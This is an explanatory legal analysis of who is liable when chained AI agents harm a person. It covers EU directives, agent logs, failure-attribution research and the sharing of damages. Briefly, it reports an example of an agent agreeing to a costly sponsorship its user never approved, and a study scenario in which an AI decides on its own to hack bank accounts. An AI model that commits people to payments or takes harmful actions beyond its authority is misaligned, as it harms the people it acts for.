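The draft AI Liability Directive's most useful provision for agent chains would have let a court order disclosure from a company the victim was not suing, if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rule binds only the defendant. Under the draft, Marta might have obtained A's records while suing only B.

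But Article 3 applied only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Commission limited it this way because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those systems, and the Commission did not want to impose similar record-keeping on everyone else. An assistant that pays bills and a pharmacy's billing agent are probably not high-risk, so Marta would have had to rely on national rules for her evidence.

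Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, found further weaknesses in the proposal. Claimants had to ask the company for evidence first, which let it drag out the dispute. A defendant that hid evidence risked only a presumption of fault, not of causation, which can be just as hard to prove.

### The presumption of causation

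Article 4 was the centre of the draft, and it applied to AI systems of every risk level. It allowed a court to presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant had to meet three conditions:

1. She proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
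2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. She proved that the output had caused the damage.

The presumption therefore covered only the causal link between the company's fault and the AI's output. Running an AI system outside its permitted area of operation, where the damage then happened, would probably have met the second condition, but failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not, because that is unlikely to have affected what the AI did.

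A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system also had to prove a breach of certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight or accuracy. The provider could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For other systems, the court first had to find that proving the link would be excessively difficult for the claimant. Private users had extra protection. In a claim against Marta over what her assistant did, the presumption would apply only if she had materially interfered with how it operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was required and able to do so.

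The Commission chose this design because it was the mildest option. It decided against reversing the burden of proof because it feared this would hamper innovation. It planned to review after five years whether some AI systems needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

The proposed directive offered less than consumer groups wanted. In the Commission's public consultation, which ended in January 2022 and drew 233 responses, consumer organisations, citizens and universities strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and introducing strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. Smaller companies were relatively open to easing the burden of proof, although businesses warned against shifting it completely.

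Bertolini's main objection concerned the third condition. In one of his examples, a partly automated car leaves the road and hits a parked vehicle. If the "AI system" is the whole car, its output obviously caused the crash, and victims could use the presumption after almost any accident involving such a car. If the court first has to establish whether the driver or the software was steering, the victim must solve the hardest part of causation before she gets any help proving it, a problem Bertolini called circular.

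He expected claimants to choose simpler national rules where they could, as claimants had done in 20% of the cases in which the old product liability law could have applied. His claim that only breaches of AI-specific duties would have counted as fault is less convincing. It was broadly true for providers of high-risk systems, but the draft's preamble expressly included general duties such as traffic rules.

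### Whether the presumption would have reached across a chain

In Marta's case, the harmful output was a payment by A's agent, which had relied on a message from B's agent. The table shows how Article 4 would have worked if each company's fault were matched with the output of its own agent.

| Step | Claim against A | Claim against B |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Marta proves that a careful company would have checked the account holder's name | Marta proves that a careful company would have labelled the account numbers |
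| From fault to output | The court presumes that the missing check led to the payment | The court presumes that the careless design led to the unlabelled message |
| From output to loss | Easy, because the payment itself caused the loss | Hard, because Marta must prove that the message led A's agent to choose the wrong account |

Against B, the presumption would have covered a step that Marta hardly needs help proving, since it is obvious that an agent with no rule about labels may send a message without them. She would have had to prove the obscure step, which happened inside A's agent, without the presumption.

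The claim against A looks better, but the draft directive covered only non-contractual claims, and Marta has a contract with A. French law, which compensates financial loss more readily, generally requires people in her position to sue under the contract. The presumption would have helped her more if the last agent in the chain had belonged to someone with whom she had no contract.

Article 4 can also be read more generously, because it referred to the output of "the AI system" without requiring that system to be the defendant's own. *AI Liability*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, likewise describes the draft as allowing claims against any person whose fault influenced the AI system. B was responsible for the message that A's agent received as input. On this reading, Marta could have asked the court to presume that B's carelessness caused A's agent to pay the wrong account. She would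 then have had little difficulty proving the remaining link, since the payment plainly caused her loss.

This reading fits the wording and the Commission's stated purpose, which was to help people who cannot prove that a company's input caused an AI system's output. B would have replied that the Commission was thinking of the provider and the user of a single system, as its examples suggest. Because the Directive was withdrawn, no court will settle the point. The argument would also have been weaker in a longer chain. If five other agents had summarised or rewritten B's message before A's agent paid, a judge might have doubted that B's missing labels were reasonably likely to have influenced the result.

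Even on the generous reading, Marta must prove that B was careless and that B had a duty to protect her from this kind of loss. B would deny carelessness, arguing that its message contained the correct account number and that A's agent should have checked the name. In Germany her claim would probably fail for lack of such a duty before the court considered causation, so a presumption about causation would not help her.

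A human in the chain could have removed the presumption, because the draft did not cover damage from a human decision in which AI had only supplied information or advice. If a clerk had read B's message, picked the wrong account and made the payment, the Commission would have considered the case no harder to prove than one without AI. That makes sense if the clerk really made a choice, but less so if the clerk approves hundreds of payments a day on an agent's recommendation.

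### How the draft failed

The Commission published the draft on 28 September 2022, the same day as its proposal for the new Product Liability Directive. The Parliament had wanted to go further, and in 2020 it voted for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member behind that resolution, then became the Parliament's rapporteur (lead negotiator) on the new draft. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, discussions stopped until the AI Act was finished. The Commission then sent an updated text in July 2024.

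By that time the draft had little support among governments. Mason Hayes & Curran report that a group of countries led by France questioned whether it was necessary and found it too complex. The Parliament was divided too. Stieffatre reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* that in early 2025 Voss defended the draft as a way to bring 27 national liability laws together, but also told colleagues that they would consider dropping it if they could not add value.

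On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the draft AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Voss blamed lobbying and told IAPP that large technology companies were "terrified" of liability for the harm their systems cause. CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision and asked the Commission to simplify more of its rules.

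Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection disagreed with Voss. In May 2025 it called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, wrote to the Commission that year asking for an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

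The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in the summer. According to Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that member states would have applied the rules in different ways. This is a strange reason for having no common rules, because member states now apply 27 sets of their own. It is a better argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every country and leaves less room for national variation.

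Kroet also reports that Tiemo Wölken, a German Socialist, sued the Commission for access to its documents on the withdrawal. He pointed out that the Commission had announced the withdrawal after President Ursula von der Leyen met US Vice President JD Vance in Paris. The timing does not prove that Vance influenced the decision, since the resistance from member states would be enough to explain it.

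The EU's Official Journal published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Fault-based claims over AI now generally depend on national law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026.

### What the Parliament's own studies recommended

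The Parliament commissioned two studies of the draft, and neither recommended passing it unchanged.

Hacker (2024) proposed turning the directive into a regulation on liability for software in general that combined fault-based and strict liability. He also wanted it to cover general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems. This wider scope would have suited agent chains better, because a chain can include conventional software and agents that are not high-risk. Hacker criticised the Commission for cutting short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability.

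Bertolini ranked four options. His first choice was strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator answering to the victim. His second was to rewrite the draft directive around a clear fault-based rule for high-risk AI. Simply withdrawing the draft came third, because countries would then write their own laws, and he cited Germany's rules on automated driving as an early example. Keeping the draft as it stood came last, because he thought it would cause most of the same confusion and make a better law harder to pass later.

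The last part of that ranking is debatable. A weak presumption would have helped some victims a little, and the five-year review would at least have put strict liability back on the agenda. But his study is awkward for politicians who simply want the old text back. His own preferred rule would not help Marta recover her €4,000 either, since it covers only high-risk systems.

### The dispute in October 2026

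The Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, when it debated global rules for AI a few months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Stanciuc quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, as calling the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urging the Commission to propose the law again. The Greens agreed, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient.

The dispute only partly follows party lines. Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, but in the debate he proposed an international inspection system for AI that would include liability requirements, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The industry is not uniformly opposed to liability either. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks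 on their own.

The AI Act gives an injured person no claim for compensation. The Commission acknowledged in 2022 that rules of this kind "do not provide individual relief" to people who have suffered damage. It added that the Act requires companies to keep records on high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them. The final Act lets people complain to a regulator, but if the regulator fines the company, none of the money goes to the victim. Benifei made this point about fines in an interview shortly before the debate.

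The Act can still help a claimant indirectly. A company that ignored its duties under the Act will find it harder to persuade a national court that it was careful. In Germany, lawyers could also argue that some of those duties count as laws meant to protect individuals, which would allow claims for purely financial losses. But most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they would do little to help Marta.

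Kokalari has a stronger argument about cost. She said that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors while the left demands more regulation. Bertolini answers that liability rules are hardly a compliance cost, because they apply only after somebody has suffered harm. This slightly understates the cost, since companies have to insure against claims in advance. Still, a company that harms nobody would have had far less to do under the withdrawn draft than under the AI Act.

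Soares reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", and that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability. Síkela did not claim that the existing laws cover everything. The Commission does not appear to have changed its position since the debate.

If the Commission changed its mind and proposed a new liability law, the law would take years to help anyone. The withdrawn draft would have given member states two years to write it into national law, and would have covered only damage that occurred after that. The Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day in 2022, will have taken more than four years to start applying. At the same speed, a law proposed in early 2027 would first help people harmed in 2031.

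## Reconstructing which agent caused the harm

Whichever law Marta relies on, she has to show what happened between the three agents. Her best evidence is the interaction log, a time-stamped record of the messages, tool calls and approvals that passed through an agent. A thorough log also records the agent's instructions and the exact version of its AI model, because providers often change both. Each company normally holds only its own log, so even after a court orders disclosure, somebody still has to interpret the logs together.

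### What the three logs contain

Suppose Marta's lawyer obtains all the logs on the overdose. The entries that matter might look like this.

| Log | Information received | What the agent did | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prescription: 10 mg once a day | Requested a renewal | "10 mg" |
| B | "10 mg" | Entered 10 mg as a single dose and added the usual three doses a day | "10 mg, three times a day" |
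| C | "10 mg, three times a day" | Compared 10 mg with the limit per dose | "Approved" |

No log contains an error message. A's log shows that its agent left out "once a day", but not that anyone misread the result. B's log shows that its agent added a schedule nobody had sent, but the schedule is a normal one for this medicine. C's log shows a routine approval. The lawyer can find the mistake only by comparing the prescription in A's log with the order in B's log, where once a day has become three times a day.

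Even that comparison takes some work, because each company probably gives the order its own reference number, and B's agent may have handled several orders for 10 mg in the same minute. If B kept the final order but not the incoming message, the lawyer could not tell from B's log whether A's agent left out the frequency or B's agent ignored it.

### Running the agents again

An investigator could send the same message to B's agent again and watch what it does. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so the agent might ask for clarification the second time. B may also have replaced the model since the overdose. A hundred reruns would show how often the agent misreads such messages, which could help prove carelessness, but they would not replace a missing record of what it did on the day of the overdose.

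Reruns are more informative if the investigator changes one thing at a time. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that, where feasible, varies the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If the cause still cannot be isolated, the system records it as "multi-cause or unknown". A court, however, must decide the case, and if the cause remains unknown, the claimant normally loses unless a presumption helps her.

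A similar experiment on Marta's chain would need three companies to make their agents available together, ideally in the versions they were running at the time.

### Three causes and no ranking

A's missing frequency, B's guess and C's missing daily limit all pass the "but for" test of causation, because correcting any one of them would have prevented the overdose, but the test does not rank them.

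Marta generally has to show only that a company's carelessness or defective product was *a* cause of her injury, so this is not a problem for her. The ranking matters more to the companies when they divide the damages.

The test is also uncertain because it relies on predicting what would have happened otherwise. A could argue that B's agent would have ignored the words "once a day", since its order form has a field only for single doses. If that is true, A's omission made no difference, and A may escape liability. A could check this by sending B's agent a complete message, but only if B cooperates or a court orders B to.

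### How well AI can find the faulty agent

Developers face a similar problem when a system of several agents fails, and researchers have tested whether AI can investigate such failures. Who&When, an early benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks. Human experts marked the responsible agent in each log and the earliest step whose error caused the failure. An AI model reads the log and tries to identify both. In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

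Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on logs from the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 82% of the long ones, which average 29. It found the right step in 51% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. The percentages for long logs appear to come from only 28 cases, so they are rough. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method that first filters out irrelevant steps found the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time across two sets of logs.

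Some researchers report much higher accuracy, but on artificial failures. *Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by replaying part of a successful run and then inserting an error. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026), so every labelled error passes the "but for" test.

In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that found the exact step in about 91% of the text logs from this benchmark, but its accuracy was 27% and 37% on two sets of natural failures. On types of agent system left out of its training, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always blaming the last step.

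The artificial logs can contain clues that reveal where the error was inserted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined a group of logs in which the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these logs had learned to rely on this clue. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

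In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 natural failures with complete logs. An AI investigator named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When it could see only the agents' outputs, and not their inputs or the system's design, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy on the step only from 30% to 33%. A company in a chain usually sees only the messages that other companies' agents send it, so its own investigation is likely to be closer to the lower figures.

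Marta's case is easier than most of these because her chain has only three messages, and a pharmacist who read all three would spot the problem in a minute. The experiments are more informative about long chains, where nobody could read every message.

### Experts who disagree

These accuracy figures are based on the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper concludes that several explanations can be valid at once, and that AI models perform better when a test allows for this.

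The definition of the faulty step can also decide who gets the blame. In Who&When, the faulty step is the earliest decisive error, which in Marta's chain would be A's missing frequency or B's guess. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed. By that definition, C is at fault if its dose check was meant to protect patients. Each company could therefore hire an expert who uses a defensible definition to blame another company.

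### What this accuracy would mean in court

In an English or American civil case, a probability above 50% is usually enough, so a tool that identifies the right agent 82% of the time seems to meet that standard easily. A German judge would probably require more.

But a tool's average accuracy is not the probability that it is right about Marta's case. It may be almost always right in simple cases but seldom right in the complicated ones that reach a court. Its answer should count for more if its developers have tested it on similar chains, but such tests hardly exist because the benchmarks mostly use logs from a single system that one team could record from end to end.

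Marta also has to prove more than which agent caused the harm. To show that B was careless or that its agent was defective, her lawyer has to say what B should have done differently, which usually means identifying the step that caused the failure. On natural failures, the best methods identify the right step only around 50% of the time or less. US federal courts also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so a tool that misses the right step about half the time would be easy to challenge.

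For now, these tools are better suited to helping investigators find evidence than to serving as evidence. On one set of natural failures, the real error was among the three steps ranked highest by Duan and colleagues' program in 78% of cases. An expert with thousands of messages to read could sensibly start with those three steps. The models in these studies are already out of date, so current ones may do better.

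### Sorting cases by what the log shows

Even a complete and undisputed log does not settle who is responsible. *Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao, proposes that courts look at the harmful step and put four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the agent have permission for that step?
4. Was the step risky, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

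The answers help to sort the case into one of three types.

| Type | What the log shows | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controlled each step | Ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply |
| Collaborative planning | A person set the goal and the agent chose the means, or the agent gave advice and a person acted on it | Liability depends on who controlled the means, or on whether the agent made its uncertainty clear |
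| Autonomous drift | Nothing connects the harmful step to a goal the person set | The developer is strictly liable for a defective design |

In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so Yao classes the case as collaborative planning. But he had never approved such a payment, so the companies that let the agent commit him to it without a spending cap or confirmation may be liable.

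Marta's case would also be collaborative planning, because she asked for a renewal and every later step served that goal. The fourth question helps her, because nobody asked her to confirm the order. The framework is less useful for deciding which of A, B and C caused the harm. It is meant to find the point where an agent departed from what the person had authorised, but Marta's agents never knowingly did anything except renew a prescription. Yao designed the framework for a person working with one AI system and expects the evidence to become more complicated when agents delegate to one another.

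Promise theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions, focuses more on the handoffs. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Mark Burgess argues that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and that an agent receiving a message is free to reject it. The receiver is therefore responsible for what it accepts. B would be responsible for accepting a dose without a frequency, and C would be responsible for accepting B's order without checking the total. A would bear little of the blame.

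This rule is sensible for engineers because it gives every agent a reason to check what it receives, but it is poor for compensating victims. Burgess gives the end user the "final responsibility for using the entire chain of service", and here the end user is Marta, who swallowed the tablets. He also thinks that accepting a tool's terms of service transfers responsibility for safe use to the user. The new Product Liability Directive does not let a provider avoid liability for Marta's injury that way.

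### Whom ordinary people blame

Judges and juries also rely on common sense when they decide what caused something. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that studied these intuitions in people in the UK and the US.

In Carro and Lagnado's basic story, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the losses on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 80 and the user 42. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI's rating fell to 62 and the user's rose to 82. Another experiment added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and blamed the user less, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

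The final experiment, which comes closest to an agent chain, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the tool at 78 and the model at 69. The user's rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. Lawyers could try to use this effect. A company might describe a chain as many separate components to make its own part look small, while Marta's lawyer might describe the same chain as one service.

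It is unclear how far these findings apply to Marta's case. All the stories involved an obvious crime, whereas her agents only misunderstood one another. Participants could also put most of the blame on the AI, but a court cannot order software to pay.

### Records that would make the investigation easier

Several measures could help courts reconstruct what happened. One is an **agent identifier**, a code that shows other companies which company runs an agent and, ideally, which version of the agent it is. With identifiers, Marta's lawyer could learn from the pharmacy's records that the insurer's agent came from provider C.

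With a **signed record of delegation**, A's agent would carry a digital document stating that Marta had authorised it to renew one prescription, within set limits and until a set date. B's agent could check the signature before acting, and any later change to the document would be detectable. The record would prove who authorised what, but it would not have prevented the overdose, because "10 mg" is ambiguous whether or not it is signed.

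A shared log format would probably help Marta most. Web services can already use a standard called Trace Context to pass a reference number from one service to the next, so engineers can follow a single request. If all three agents had used such a number, her lawyer could find the matching entries at once. A format that required a frequency with every dose would have prevented the injury.

Tomašev and colleagues would go further and have agents deal with each other in controlled marketplaces with auditing rules. The marketplace operator could then hold the complete record that no company has now, but it would also hold a lot of sensitive information.

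### The AI Act's logging rules

Article 12 of the AI Act already requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

These rules have large gaps for an agent chain. They cover only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027. A's assistant and B's ordering agent are probably not high-risk, though C's dose check might be if it counts as a medical device. The Act also does not require different companies to use the same reference number or record messages in compatible formats.

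Marta has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so a company could delete its logs after six months, two and a half years before her time runs out.

### Privacy, cost and the temptation to keep poor records

Keeping everything for longer also creates privacy problems. The logs in this case contain health data, and the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once it is no longer needed. One compromise is for each company to keep its own messages and give the others only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Nobody would have to share Marta's prescription, and a court could still check whether A or B had altered a message.

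Trade secrets are a more manageable problem, because courts can restrict who sees an agent's instructions, which may reveal how a company works. Cost depends on how much the company records. Three short messages take up almost no space, but every document and web page an agent has read takes up a lot, and the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that an investigator needs those inputs.

The hardest problem is that a company that keeps detailed logs may be collecting evidence against itself. *Acting with AI* acknowledges this conflict of interest and proposes that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design. Courts could also assume that the missing records would have hurt the company, or make it prove it was not responsible. Without a rule like this, careful record-keepers would be easier to sue than careless ones, and companies that expected claims to fail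 for lack of proof would have less reason to spend money on safety.

This remedy works less well in a chain. If B has no log, a court can hold that against B, but the missing log may also conceal a mistake by A, whose otherwise good records don't show what B's agent did with A's message. A company that deletes its logs on a lawful schedule also has a reasonable excuse for not having them. Marta's lawyer should therefore ask every company, as soon as possible, to preserve its records, which is difficult while she does not know that providers B and C exist.

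## Dividing the loss among several companies

Suppose the logs survive and a court finds all three providers liable for Marta's overdose. It puts 50% of the responsibility on B, whose agent guessed the schedule, 30% on A and 20% on C. Her loss is €60,000, so B's share is €30,000, A's is €18,000 and C's is €12,000. But B is insolvent and will pay nothing.

### Who bears the missing share

Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. Marta collects €18,000 from A and €12,000 from C and never gets the other €30,000.

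Under joint and several liability, each liable company owes her the full €60,000, but she cannot collect more than that in total. She could demand all of it from C. C could then seek recourse, which means claiming the others' shares from them, but only A could pay.

Legal systems differ on who bears B's missing €30,000. German and French law spread it over the remaining debtors, including the one that has already paid. If A and C split it in the ratio of their own shares, three to two, A ends up paying €36,000 and C €24,000. Without such a rule, C would end up paying €42,000, although it bore only a fifth of the responsibility.

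| Rule | Marta collects | A finally pays | C finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | €30,000 | €18,000 | €12,000 |
| Joint and several, B's share spread in proportion | €60,000 | €36,000 | €24,000 |
| Joint and several, Marta sues C, B's share not spread | €60,000 | €18,000 | €42,000 |

Proportionate liability also gives A and C a reason to blame B, which is insolvent and may not bother to defend itself. Each percentage point of responsibility they shift to B costs Marta €600. If they persuade the court that B was 80% responsible, she gets €12,000. Under joint and several liability, shifting blame to B would not reduce what she collects.

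Companies object that joint liability makes them pay the share of an insolvent company they did not choose to work with, as C would for B. But a daily limit in C's agent would have prevented the whole overdose, not just a fifth of it. Somebody also has to bear B's unpaid share, and Marta has the best claim to be spared because she did nothing wrong. The objection is stronger in a long chain, where a company with 1% of the responsibility could have to pay the entire bill.

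### The Product Liability Directive

Under Article 12 of the European Union's new directive, companies that are liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, so Marta can collect everything from A or C. Article 14 gives the company that pays her a right of recourse against the others but leaves the details to national law, which therefore also determines who bears B's share.

Under Article 13, Marta can collect the full €60,000 from the providers even if a court would put a quarter of the blame on the pharmacy. The providers may be able to recover €15,000 from the pharmacy, but they need a basis in national law, because Article 14 covers recourse only against companies that are liable under the directive.

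Article 12 makes an exception for small software makers. If A builds a small firm's dose-reading program into its assistant, A can agree in the contract to give up its recourse against the firm. The firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the program on the market, which roughly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group cannot qualify by putting the software in a small subsidiary.

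The waiver binds A but not Marta, who can still sue the small firm. If she sues A instead, A may have to bear the whole loss, even if the small firm's program caused all of it. The exception covers only software that a manufacturer integrates into its product, so it would not obviously apply to an agent that A's assistant connects to through an open protocol.

Article 15, which stops providers from limiting their liability to Marta by contract, does not stop companies from limiting what they owe one another.

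### American states

In the US, the outcome for Marta would vary by state. When the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, restated this area of law in 2000, it found no majority rule and set out five alternatives.

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence cases, so she would collect €30,000 there. Texas generally imposes it only on a defendant with more than 50% of the responsibility. B has exactly 50%, so no company is jointly liable. Raising B's share to 51% would not help her, because B is insolvent and would be the only company liable for the full amount.

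Under California law, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as hospital bills, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If €20,000 of Marta's €60,000 is for pain and suffering, A and C together owe her the other €40,000 plus their half of the €20,000, so she collects €50,000.

California courts make an exception for companies that made or sold the same defective product. Each company can owe the full amount, including the part for pain and suffering. Marta's lawyer might therefore argue that B's agent was a component of A's product, and A would insist that they were separate products that exchanged messages.

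### Only companies already shown to be liable

Joint liability helps Marta only against companies that she has shown to be liable for the same damage. If she can prove a defect in B's agent but nothing against A or C, her €60,000 claim is valid only against B, which has no money. The GDPR's joint liability rule, in Article 82, has a similar limit.

But she does not have to prove a case against every company. If she succeeds against B and C, she can collect the full amount from C, which then has a strong reason to investigate A. C can read logs and afford experts, so it is better placed than she is to investigate. It may still struggle to get A's records, because the directive's disclosure rules are for people claiming compensation and do not clearly cover a dispute over recourse.

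B and C share liability with A only for "the same damage". If A's assistant also corrupted Marta's private files while renewing the prescription, and restoring them cost €2,000, B and C would not owe her that money.

### When nobody knows which company did it

Sometimes a victim can show that one of several companies caused the harm but not which one. Courts have developed exceptions for this problem, mostly in cases about guns, asbestos and medicines.

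In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California fired at a quail and a pellet hit Charles Summers in the eye. Both hunters had been careless, but Summers could not prove whose gun had fired the pellet. The state's supreme court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative causation, and the German and Dutch civil codes contain versions of it.

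England has a narrower exception for asbestos. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose fibres had caused it. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. Four years later, it limited each employer's liability to a proportionate share, but Parliament quickly restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma.

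Alternative causation does not solve the earlier puzzle, in which only one of three agents garbled a dose and the logs do not show which. Both hunters had fired carelessly, but two of the three providers may have done nothing wrong, so applying the rule could make innocent companies pay.

The rule would fit better if all three providers had carelessly released agents prone to garbling doses. Even then, Marta might not need the rule, because she could try to use the directive's presumption of causation against all three. It is unclear whether one provider could rebut the presumption just by pointing out that the other two were equally likely causes.

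No exception is necessary in Marta's actual case, because all three omissions in her chain pass the ordinary "but for" test. The hunters, by contrast, fired independently, and only one pellet mattered.

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that pregnant women had taken to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could rarely find out whose pills their mothers had taken. California's supreme court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

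The court later confirmed that each company owed only its market share of the damages, so the daughters could not recover the shares of companies that had disappeared. In a 1992 case about the same drug, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected dividing liability by market share and held that each manufacturer could be liable for the full damage.

Market-share liability is roughly fair for DES because the companies used the same formula. A company that sold 40% of the pills probably caused about 40% of the injuries.

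Agents are not interchangeable like that. Suppose pharmacies process 10 million orders, 6 million with B's agent and 4 million with a rival's. B's agent misreads one order in 100,000 and the rival's misreads one in 10,000, so B's makes 60 errors and the rival's makes 400. If the victims cannot tell which agent handled their orders, market-share liability would make B pay 60% of the damages, although its agent made only 13% of the errors. The error rates would also depend on the agents that send the orders, since B's agent might never misread a dose that came with a time unit.

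The method also requires that the companies sell the same product. A sells a personal assistant, B an ordering agent and C an approval agent, so they have no common market to measure shares of. The closest match to DES would be several firms hosting identical copies of one open-weight model, with no record of which firm's copy produced a harmful answer. Each firm's share of the traffic could then be used in place of its share of sales, provided all the firms had given the model the same instructions and tools.

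### Contracts that move the loss in advance

Companies can agree on much of this before anyone is hurt, often by capping liability in their contracts. B's contract with the pharmacy might limit B's liability to a year's fees, say €6,000. If the pharmacy has to pay Marta €60,000 for its own carelessness, the cap could leave the pharmacy with at least €54,000 of the loss, even if B were solvent and mostly to blame.

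Companies can also agree on an indemnity, a promise to reimburse someone else's losses. Before listing B as a partner, A might demand that B cover every claim that B's agent helps to cause. A could then ask B for the full €60,000, not just B's 50%. The indemnity is worth very little once B is insolvent, and it does not stop C from seeking A's share from A.

Both tools require the companies to have dealt with each other beforehand. If A's assistant finds B's agent through an open protocol, A and B may have no contract. A court would then have to divide the loss between them under the general rules on recourse.

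### The JPMorgan terms

A company can also use its terms to leave losses with the customer. The 18 March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) includes terms for customers who give an AI agent access to their accounts. The bank treats the agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally" and does not have to investigate whether they are valid. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority.

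The bank tightened these terms on 27 October. According to Colliander's *Bankerna* (2026), outside parties may no longer log in with a customer's credentials, and a customer who lets in an external AI anyway accepts all the risks and losses. JPMorgan also blocks such agents when it detects them. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) quotes the bank as saying it still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers.

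Wells Fargo, Citi and PNC have also changed their terms. Citi's customers bear the loss even if hackers break into the AI tool, although the terms do not cover Citi's own agents. Wells Fargo makes customers keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission. JPMorgan's March agreement already required customers to keep and produce such proof, although Colliander cites a report that Wells Fargo seemed to be the first bank to tie liability to it.

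According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, does not want customers to be the only ones who pay for accidents with their money. He thinks AI developers should also be directly responsible.

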